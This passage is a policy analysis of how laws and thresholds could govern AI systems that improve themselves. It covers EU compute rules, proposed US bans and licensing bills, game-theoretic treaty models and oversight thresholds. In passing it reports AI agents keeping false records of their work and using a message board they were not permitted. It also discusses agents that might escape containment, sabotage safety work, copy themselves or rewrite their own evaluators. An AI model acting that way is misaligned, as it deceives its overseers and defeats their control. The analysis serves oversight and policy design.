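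Take a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The line is a third of that, or 10<sup>25</sup>:

| Modification | Training compute | Share of the original | Over the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scaffold | 0 | 0% | No |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 17% | No |
| Extensive further training | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40% | Yes |

A scaffold that an agent writes for itself never reaches the threshold, however much it adds to the agent's abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rewriting would count as zero, because it ran existing models without training them. But a firm could cross the threshold by training a model extensively on a new language, even if this made the model no more dangerous.

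If a firm doesn't know how much computing the original developer used and can't estimate it, it should use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. In the example, the threshold for a model with systemic risk would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The fine-tuning in the second row would exceed this threshold, but it would not exceed the one that applies when the firm knows the developer's figure.

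For most models, the modifying firm has to document only its own changes. But the example model is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold for systemic risk, so a firm that modified it enough to come under the rules would have to meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

It's less clear whether the Commission could find a significant change below the compute threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case test in which the compute figure only raises a presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, saying that firms become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Even under the broader reading,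 a firm that changed only the scaffold could argue that it hadn't modified the model.

The one-third rule has a more basic limit for recursive self-improvement, because it applies only to firms that modify another developer's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computing the developer adds. Anthropic could therefore use Claude to improve an existing version of Claude without ever triggering the rule. It would still have its duties as the model's provider, but a regulator couldn't learn from the rule that the model had changed a great deal.

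This makes sense for the rule's original purpose of deciding who is responsible for a model after someone else changes it. The original developer is already responsible. A high threshold also spares the many firms that fine-tune models for ordinary business use. But treating the rule as a general measure of how much a model has changed would be a mistake.

### How far the medical approach carries over

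The FDA's plan works best when a device has a fixed use, the manufacturer can list the changes, and someone can measure the harm if an update goes wrong. AlphaEvolve's search for a faster kernel nearly meets these conditions. It had one task and could edit only marked blocks of code, and Google could check the speed and the output. A regulator could probably approve a plan for this search, but the search is also among the cases where a licence seems least necessary.

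A general research agent is much harder to fit into these rules. If its intended use is "AI research", almost any new ability falls within that use. The company also can't list the agent's discoveries in advance, because the agent is meant to find them.

The plan could instead list the parts that the agent may change. It might allow edits to prompts and tools but not to the evaluator or the monitoring software. This would be a modification threshold with a testing protocol attached, and an inspector could check it. It would limit which parts change, but not how much more capable the changes make the agent.

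Measuring the harm is the biggest obstacle. A hospital can count missed emergencies, but a research agent's worst effects may be rare or take months to appear. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its agent tries to escape its restrictions in fewer than one in a million tasks. If it never sees an attempt, it needs this many independent tasks:

ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

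If an agent rewrote itself every four hours, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, the company would have to run about 200 tests a second to finish before the next version arrived. The tests would also have to resemble real work closely enough that the agent behaved the same way in both.

Parts of the FDA's protocol could still be useful. A company could set its passing scores before it sees the results, keep some tests hidden from the agent and its developers, and compare every version with the first. It would have to choose the first version carefully, because doing as well as an unsafe original is little evidence that a later version is safe.

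The company could also use shadow deployment, an option from the FDA's discussion paper in which a device handles real cases but nobody acts on its output. A new research agent could propose edits to training code for two weeks while only the old agent's edits took effect. Staff could then compare the two. This would take time and computing power, and it wouldn't reveal problems that arise only when the new agent's edits take effect, but it would test the agent on the company's actual work.

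Rollback also carries over, but with a serious limitation. A company can restore an old scaffold or set of weights in minutes if it keeps a copy where the agent can't alter it. But if the newer version has already changed the training code, written new tests or helped train another model, restoring the old version leaves that work in place. The company would need a record of everything each version had changed, and would have to decide how much to check or discard. The longer it waited, the more of its later research would depend on that work.

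## US bills to ban self-improving AI and license advanced systems

Two proposals in the US Congress would stop the most advanced AI development until a new agency is ready to approve it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Five days later, news came out that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which targets self-improving AI more directly.

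Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the Sanders-Casar bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it as still in committee in the autumn. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Before the November elections, Sanders and Casar told reporters that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

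Khanna's bill was at an earlier stage. When *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) described it on 29 September, Khanna had given the broadcaster CNBC a summary but hadn't introduced the bill. So for now, its exact definitions matter less than the kind of rule he wants.

### What Sanders and Casar propose

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and execute a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

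The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, and California's is ten times higher. The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Whoever controlled the department's budget and appointments would therefore have a lot of power over the length of the pause. Congress could prolong it by leaving posts unfunded, or an administration could shorten it by issuing weak rules quickly.

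After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

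A company that broke the bans could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the company would be forced to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison term would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people outside companies who violated the law recklessly. By contrast, a 2025 Senate bill would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That is at least $365 million a year, which a leading AI company might decide to pay.

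In American criminal law, acting recklessly usually means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. An engineer who never intended to build superintelligence could therefore face prison if a court decided that she had seen the danger and carried on, so she would want to know exactly what the law forbids.

### How the definition changed in September

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September as "forthcoming legislation" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They hadn't yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gave a broader definition than their press release three weeks later (reprinted in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

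| | Early September | 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | "match or exceed" human performance | "exceeds" human performance |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Potential ability | Includes systems that "can easily be modified" to reach this level | Not mentioned |
| Danger | Able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or "undermining" the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

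Suppose regulators divide human thinking into 100 domains, and a system matches people in 60 and exceeds them in 40. The system is illegal under the early wording, because it matches or exceeds people in all 100, but legal under the later wording, because it exceeds them in fewer than half. If it then improves itself and pulls ahead in 11 more domains, it becomes illegal under the later wording too, even if its developers changed nothing. The result also depends on how the domains are divided. A system that exceeds people at programming will be ahead in most domains much sooner if each programming language counts separately. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person, a trained professional or the best person in the world.

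The words "can easily be modified" matter more for self-improvement than the change from "match" to "exceeds". In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, a better scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a coding benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%. A definition that includes easy modifications would count the higher score. Without those words, a company could argue that its model falls below the threshold until someone builds the better scaffold. However, the release is only a summary, and the full bill may cover modifications in another clause.

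### The clauses on AI that develops AI

The bill also targets what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", and the release quotes him as wanting to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

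Accounts of these precursors differ. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that have them, while Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because a company whose system showed a warning sign might be inspected, but under a ban its executives might go to prison.

In either case, the clause would apply to what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses that ability. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small commercial model released in early 2025, could rewrite its own scaffold once researchers gave it access to the files, so a literal reading might cover most coding models on sale. Deception raises the same problem of breadth. METR found false records of what agents had done in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated earlier this year.

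According to Stan, Khanna's ban would cover models that recursively self-improve, and models that "on their own" alter their main goals or the controls that contain them or shut them down. The ban would stay in force until the government had set up safeguards and an agency had approved the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading AI company and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and those who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, would face criminal penalties. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

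Khanna based his plan on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research. A narrower bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, the AI Kill Switch Act, works without a definition of self-improvement. Lieu's office says it would close a gap in the law by ensuring that the largest developers can shut down a system that causes serious harm or escapes human control.

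### What would be illegal

The bills would treat the three systems from earlier sections very differently:

| | Pause on systems above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Sanders-Casar precursor clause, if it is a ban | Khanna's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's search for a faster kernel | Illegal if speeding up Gemini's training counts as developing Gemini | Unclear, because AlphaEvolve changed training code and not itself | Unclear, because people chose the problem and deployed the result |
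| Darwin Gödel Machine | Probably legal, because nobody trained a model | Probably illegal, because the agent rewrote its own tools | Unclear, because the agent changed but the model didn't |
| Claude's work on Anthropic's next model | Illegal | Unclear, because people still make the main decisions | Probably legal as long as people really direct and approve it |

The pause is the easiest part to apply. Anthropic couldn't develop a new leading model, with or without Claude's help, so until the pause ended, nobody would need to decide whether Claude's contribution counted as recursive self-improvement.

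However, research could continue below the computing limit. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold a year, after a two-year pause a company could use just under 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model that matched one trained with about 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> today. AI could help find these efficiency improvements through small experiments far below the limit. Progress would continue during a pause, though it might well be slower because researchers couldn't test their ideas at full scale.

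Oddly, the clearest violation of the precursor clause in the table is the Darwin Gödel Machine, an academic experiment that cost about $22,000 and ran in a sandbox, while Anthropic, which may have doubled its speed with AI's help, has a plausible defence. The sponsors may have meant the clause to cover only systems above the computing limit. If so, a court would have to decide whether the commercial model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine counted, although the researchers hadn't trained it and wouldn't have known how much computing went into it.

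Khanna's phrase "on their own" avoids some of these problems and brings him closer to Dean Ball, who opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI but wants the law to keep people in control of the process. Khanna's clause on objectives, containment and shutdown controls is probably the best drafted of these proposals, because it names things an inspector can find and test. His clause on recursive self-improvement would be as hard to apply as any other rule that relies on the term.

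### Tools and self-improvers

Engineers have for years let software choose the settings for training a model, a method called hyperparameter search. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls it a weak form of recursive self-improvement. Few people would want to ban it, but there is no obvious point at which software becomes dangerous between hyperparameter search and a system that designs its own successor.

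Specialists have the same difficulty. Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, joined a working group in October 2026 on when it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the members soon realised they needed to define the term more clearly. They weren't sure, for example, whether it covered an AI that did all the work while people supplied more hardware and approved each step.

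Conitzer also tried a small experiment as an ordinary user of a commercial AI, asking it to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, and when he asked for a better model, it tried and evaluated various improvements. The result was far weaker than the AI that made it, and nobody would call it dangerous. But an AI had developed a new AI with almost no human help, which is what Casar wants to stop.

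Supporters can reply that legislators rarely settle every definition themselves. Congress could leave the details to the new department, which could exempt harmless tools once it had experts to identify them. An overly broad definition is also acceptable in a temporary pause, since the point is to allow more time. This reply is good for a pause but weaker for a crime, because people need to know what is illegal before they do it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

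### Safety research uses the same methods

A ban on AI that develops AI could stop safety research done by AI agents. For example, Anthropic's agents worked without people directing each step and found a much better way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

Under Khanna's plan, the agency could approve such projects. But it would struggle to tell safety research from other AI research, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant. If the agency approved anything labelled as safety work, companies would have a strong incentive to label their other research that way.

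Conitzer gives supporters of a ban a better answer. He agrees that AI should help with alignment research, but thinks that fully automating it is close to a contradiction in terms. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people do, and they would have to get it right. He doubts that they can while they have so little idea of what to expect from that AI. In his view, some automated alignment work would be better than none if companies were going to start the process anyway, but relying on it would be a "Hail Mary". On this argument, safety research justifies exempting AI that assists researchers but does little to justify exempting AI that replaces them.

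### What the department would approve

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the department would review the plan for a system before development and the system itself before public deployment. If a company kept a research agent for its own use, the second review might never happen. The agent could also change a great deal between the two reviews. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, produced 80 versions of itself in two weeks.

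Supporters can point out that a charter applies to the company rather than to a particular system. National banks also need a charter, and federal examiners work full time inside the largest ones. The examiners don't approve every loan, but they check how the bank chooses borrowers and can intervene if it takes too many risks. Khanna's embedded auditors could do a similar job. This is the strongest argument for licensing in this area, because an auditor who is there all year can follow a process that never produces a finished product.

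AI auditors would need some idea of what they were trying to prevent, whereas bank examiners already know roughly what a failing bank looks like. The members of Conitzer's working group listed many conditions for going ahead in a spreadsheet. These included fixing cybersecurity weaknesses, making sure that the resulting AI wouldn't take over most of the universe by sending out space probes, and understanding how to align much more advanced systems.

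Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a faster version of today's AI, which would break into computers and prove theorems more easily. Others pictured AI that ran factories and acted directly in the physical world, or AI that understood the world in a way people couldn't follow. A regulator worried about faster hacking could require better security and test for it, but it is hard to see what a company could submit for approval if the concern is an AI whose reasoning nobody can follow.

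Officials might also approve too much. Conitzer gives the example of a bail judge who may be reluctant to overrule an AI that has labelled someone "high-risk". An auditor who needs an AI to explain what another AI has changed would be in a worse position, since the judge at least knows the subject well.

### Small changes and open models

An inspector can't tell from finished code like AlphaEvolve's whether an engineer or an AI wrote it, so they would need records of how each change was made to enforce a ban on self-improvement.

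Khanna's penalties for disabling logging would help here, because proving that someone switched off a log is much easier than proving that a line of code came from an illegal process. Employees might also report violations. Several current staff at AI companies have endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself. Signing a public statement is much less risky than reporting an employer, but the endorsements suggest that at least some insiders would want the law to work.

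None of these measures would reach a small team that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, with no auditor and no obligation to keep logs. A department could order a company to shut down a system on its own servers, but it would have trouble finding every private copy.

Supporters can reply that small teams lack the computing power to do much harm. Conitzer's experiment supports this, since his AI could train only a small model with an ordinary user's resources. Khanna would also regulate the advanced chips that leading companies use. That could make it harder for a small team to train a powerful model, but it would do little to stop the team from improving the scaffold around an existing model. Conitzer also thinks a few key algorithmic improvements might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself.

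### Rivals abroad

One of the main objections to strict American rules is that China might keep developing AI without similar limits. President Trump made this argument at the United Nations in September, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the point about China. Sanders came closer to answering it by comparing the problem to nuclear weapons. He said Ronald Reagan was a committed anti-communist and still negotiated a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

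Both bills would direct the administration to seek international agreements while using export controls to slow other countries down. These aims could conflict. The US could offer to ease restrictions on chip sales in return for a deal, but the restrictions may also convince China that the US mainly wants to stay ahead.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Some advocates want an agreement without a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, declined to endorse the Sanders-Casar bill and asked for "a more measured approach", but he had already urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

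The US and China have so far agreed only to talk. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Another exchange is due by November. The channel might be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, but it doesn't limit what either country may build.

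### Conitzer's game

People often describe the race to build self-improving AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests this with a simple model in which two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to each player. A player who starts alone therefore gets 1 − *r*, and the other gets −*r*.

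If both players start, their losses depend on whether the risks add up. If each AI system might cause a separate accident, two are about twice as dangerous as one, so both players lose 2*r*. But if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, a second attempt adds no risk and both players lose only *r*. Conitzer suspects the truth is somewhere in between.

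These are the results for one of the players:

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.25, adds up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| *r* = 0.75, adds up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| *r* = 1.5, adds up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| *r* = 1.5, doesn't add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With damage of 0.25, both players start and both end up better off. With damage of 0.75, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start, each ends up with −0.5 instead of 0. With damage of 1.5 that adds up, there is no dilemma, because starting hurts a player more than it helps. A country that believed this would stay out without a treaty, even if its rival went ahead.

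In the last row, neither player wants to start alone, since that lowers their result from 0 to −0.5. But if the other is going to start, joining in improves the result from −1.5 to −0.5. Both players can therefore settle on restraint, which is better for each, or on going ahead. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

Conitzer prefers a different story, in which two neighbours who like candles share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one person's candles will burn it all down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles might as well enjoy some too. It would be strange for them to end up in this position unless they had always lit tiny candles and suddenly only large ones were available. He suggests that AI companies may have drifted into the race similarly, by continuing a habit that used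 to be safer.

A treaty would serve a different purpose in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a country gains 0.25 by cheating even when it is sure the other will comply, so the treaty needs a penalty. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.5.

In the Stag Hunt, each country mainly needs reassurance. Suppose it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then costs it (1 − *p*)*r* on average, while starting costs it *r* − 1 whatever the other does. Holding back is therefore better if:

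*p* > 1/*r*

Each side has to be more than 67% confident in the other when damage is 1.5, but only 10% confident when damage is 10. If both governments believed that recursive self-improvement was extremely dangerous, they could reach a stable agreement without trusting each other much.

The model assumes that both players agree about the risk, but the American and Chinese governments may not. Suppose one expects damage of 0.25 and the other expects 1.5. The more optimistic government starts regardless. If a second government starting doesn't add to the damage, the more pessimistic one then does better by starting too. Joint research on the risks might therefore help a treaty as much as inspections would.

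Conitzer stresses that nobody understands the risks well enough to know what *r* is. He also notes that real companies may speed up gradually rather than make a single decision to start, leaving no clear moment when one side could accuse the other of breaking an agreement. Governments could make violations identifiable by defining a clear red line, but they would first have to agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement.

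### What inspectors could verify

The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 banned a class of missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them and let each other's inspectors visit their sites. Missiles are large, take time to build and have no civilian use. AI software has none of these features, but the chips that run it have some.

| What a treaty might limit | What inspectors could check | What they might miss |
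|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Numbers of chips, electricity use and records from the chips | A run split between several sites |
| Groups of research agents | How much computing a company uses to run its models | Whether the agents are doing AI research or serving customers |
| AI's control over training code | Permissions and approval records | Approvals that people give without reading the changes |
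| Better algorithms and scaffolds | The code itself, if the company shows it to them | Copies kept elsewhere |

Inspectors would find a high computing limit easier to check than a low one. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips took just over three months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Reaching the Sanders-Casar limit of 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time would take 3,000 chips. If each used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would need 4.5 megawatts, and a site that size could easily go unnoticed among ordinary data centres.

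Counting chips would reveal little about whether people or AI were doing the research, because a company could gradually hand more decisions to AI without changing its number of chips. To detect this, foreign inspectors would have to read internal records and probably some of the code, and they could pass what they learned to a competitor. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for fear of helping other developers, even though METR is an American nonprofit that Anthropic had invited in. It would presumably be far more reluctant to show the same material to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies would have the same worry about American inspectors.

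## Proposed thresholds, tested on the same systems

Several groups have proposed thresholds that apply to AI research itself rather than to the chips it runs on. Most of these proposals are unfinished. Some researchers list what a company should measure without saying what level would be too high, while others set a limit without saying who would check that companies stay within it.

### Proposals on autonomy

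*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen ways to track how much AI research is done by AI. Three concern autonomy: how researchers spend their time, how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as computing, instead of people. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research computing and $2 billion on researchers, so capital's share is 75%. If it triples its computing budget and hires nobody, the share rises to 90%. The company may have handed work to agents, or the same people may just be running bigger experiments. Data on how researchers spend their time would help to tell which, and Chan and colleagues recommend combining the metrics for reasons like this.

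The main duty in their proposal is to track and report. Governments would collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Bodkin and colleagues object that no one can tell from such metrics when automation has gone too far.

Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, has a definite trigger. An outside auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and studies its records. The people responsible then attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a doctoral oral exam, where they have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. No one person has to know everything, but somebody must be able to explain each important part. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, since the whole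 field lacks that understanding.

If the team fails the audit, it must stop developing the work and releasing anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until it fixes the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The audit doesn't limit how much of the work AI does, as long as people understand the result.

Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a milder duty in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If slowing AI down becomes necessary, they want thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Companies would probably accept this more readily than a halt. But somebody would have to decide which research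 is risky and which is safe, and Khanna's agency would face the same difficulty with safety projects.

### Proposals on access

Chan and colleagues also want companies to keep lists of what their agents have permission to do, which they consider one of the easier first steps. Companies would separately record incidents in which an AI system subverted the people or controls overseeing it, and governments could collect these records in confidence.

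In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers proposed four minimum precautions for companies whose agents significantly automate or speed up AI development. The company would need tools to catch agents misusing its computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs. It would also have to protect its most important software from theft, make sure its staff still understood how it trained and tested its models, and quickly tell its government about any catastrophic risk that emerged from automated research. The researchers worried that agents might sabotage safety work or set up unauthorised copies of themselves inside the company, and that governments might not notice dangerous new abilities in time. The duties are fairly concrete, but "significantly" is vague enough that a company could easily argue they don't apply yet.

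### Proposals on modification

The simplest and oldest proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. In Beijing in 2024, scientists at the meeting agreed that AI should not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The proposal makes no exception for small or harmless systems. Nobody approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's individual edits, so it would have broken this rule many times, unless the researchers' decision to start the run counted as approval of them all.

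At the other end of the scale, no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, according to a RAND paper by Sarma and colleagues. They introduce a taxonomy of self-improvement activity and favour policies that would work across a range of possible speeds of progress. They also point out that companies don't systematically report how much of a model's improvement came from AI-generated ideas. Without that information, a regulator couldn't tell whether an agent invented a training method or only implemented someone else's.

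The Institute for Security and Technology is trying to develop thresholds with AI companies, evaluators and governments, starting with a grant of $875,000. It expects self-improvement to come from many compounding gains rather than a single breakthrough, so it also wants ways to escalate a response as they build up. It has published the initiative's aims but no thresholds yet.

### Low, middle and high steps

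The table below combines these ideas into a scale. "Illustrative" marks anything that doesn't come from a named proposal.

| Step | Trigger | What an inspector could check | Duty | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: low | AI leads a tenth of a company's research tasks | A random sample of tasks, rated by an outsider | Report every quarter and admit auditors | Epoch AI's scale; the tenth and the duty are illustrative |
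| Autonomy: middle | Nobody responsible can explain an important change | The result of a comprehension audit | Pause that change and everything that depends on it | Bodkin and colleagues |
| Autonomy: high | Research goes better without human oversight | Similar projects with and without oversight | Get outside approval before continuing | Trigger from Field's interviews; duty illustrative |
| Access: low | An agent can run code on research systems | Its list of permissions | Keep the list up to date and log the agent's actions | List from Chan and colleagues; the rest is illustrative |
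| Access: middle | An agent reaches anything outside its assigned environment | Network records | Log it; if the agent evaded a control, stop the work and report it | Reporting from Chan and colleagues; the rest is illustrative |
| Access: high | An agent can start a large training run or copy an unreleased model without approval | Permissions, and tests of whether they hold | Get outside approval first | Illustrative |
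| Modification: low | A system changes its own prompts, memory or scaffold | The history of versions | Keep every version so that people can restore it | Illustrative |
| Modification: middle | A system changes how its successor learns | The code history and approval records | A person must approve the change and help to make it | International Dialogues; limiting it to successors is illustrative |
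| Modification: high | A system changes its evaluator or oversight software | A protected copy to compare with the current one | Forbid it unless people outside the project approve | Illustrative |

The high autonomy trigger comes from *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers at AI companies and universities. They expected AI to go from speeding people up, to collaborating with them, to carrying out whole cycles of research. In this last phase, removing human oversight improves results. A company could test for this by running 40 similar projects, half with human reviewers and half without. If the projects without reviewers did better, the company would have a strong commercial reason to stop using reviewers. The company could use the test to detect this incentive before acting on it, but only with a good measure of "better".

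### Five systems on the scale

| System | Autonomy | Access | Modification | What the company or researchers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML (Zoph and Le's search) | None | None | None | Nothing |
| AlphaEvolve | Probably none | Low | Middle | Keep logs; have a person approve and help with changes to Gemini's training |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Unclear | Low | Low | Keep logs and old versions |
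| Anthropic's coding tools | Low, possibly middle | Middle, possibly high | Middle | Report every quarter, face audits and have people help with training changes |
| An agent that trains its successor | High | High | High | Get outside approval for each of the high steps |

AutoML crosses none of the thresholds because it designed image classifiers and a fixed program ran its experiments. AlphaEvolve reaches the middle threshold for self-modification, but Google's engineers already direct the search and approve the result, so the threshold would require little more than some record-keeping. That seems proportionate for a 1% saving.

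The Darwin Gödel Machine is hard to place on the autonomy scale. The low trigger hardly applies, because the system was an academic experiment rather than a company with hundreds of research tasks. The middle trigger might apply, because nobody reviewed the agent's edits as it made them. For modification, the system reaches only the low step because its model never changed, even though it rewrote its own code 80 times.

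Outsiders lack some of the facts needed to judge where Anthropic stands against the proposed thresholds. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, well above the threshold of a tenth. A METR researcher found broad permissions inside the company, but that doesn't establish whether any agent could start a large training run without approval. Only an audit could determine whether staff understand the changes they approve.

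### An agent that trains its successor

Imagine that a company asks an agent to train a better research model. Nothing like this has happened in public, so the details are invented:

1. In the first week, staff choose a set of research problems as the evaluator and give the agent a small group of chips. It runs experiments and rewrites its own tools. This crosses the low steps for access and modification, so the company keeps logs and old versions.
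2. In the third week, the agent changes the successor's training data and code. This is the middle step for modification, and an engineer has to approve each change and help to make it.
3. In the sixth week, the engineers have fallen behind. The company wants to let the agent start the main training run itself, which is the high step for access.
4. In the tenth week, the successor becomes the research agent. The company compares projects and finds that they go better without reviewers, which is the high step for autonomy.
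5. In the twelfth week, the new agent solves all the problems in the evaluator and offers to write harder ones. This is the high step for modification.

The company has a sensible reason for every decision. A saturated evaluator needs harder problems, and the agent may be the best at writing them. But if the agent also writes the scoring program, the company can no longer use the scores to check whether the agent's work is good.

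To see why combinations matter, suppose the agent can make one change to the training code per round, and a small training run takes a day. If the agent can't start the run, a person takes three days to review the change and start it. One change in 20 has a serious flaw, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. After 60 days, the expected results are:

| What the agent can do without approval | Changes it tries | Flawed changes that reach a trained model |
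|---|---|---|
| Edit training code, but not start runs | 15 | 0.15 |
| Start runs, but not edit the code | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 60 | 3 |

An agent with permission both to edit and to start runs gets 20 times as many flawed changes through as an agent that can only edit. It tries four times as many changes, and each flawed one is five times as likely to reach a model because nobody reviews it. Permission to start runs adds no flawed changes by itself. A regulator that assessed the permissions separately would badly underestimate the risk of granting both.

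A rule could account for this by treating an agent that crosses two middle thresholds as if it had crossed a high one. AlphaEvolve has low access, so its classification would not change. An Anthropic agent that could both change training code and reach systems beyond its environment would need outside approval. The rule would also have to cover groups of agents, since one agent could edit the code while another started the run. In July, OpenAI's agents shared files through a message board they weren't supposed to have.

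### Companies that measure themselves

Nearly all the evidence for such thresholds comes from the companies they would restrict. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the data on AI research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Outsiders may also lose the chance to test the most capable models. Of the 20 researchers who told Field what they expected companies to do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release.

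Some of Chan and colleagues' metrics are harder to misreport than others. A company's accounts record what it spends on chips and staff, and outside groups can already estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. A company that reported little automation while its research computing tripled and its researchers wrote less code would need to explain the discrepancy. These records wouldn't show whether people understood the agents' work, so they are more useful for choosing which companies to inspect than for deciding that a company needs no inspection.

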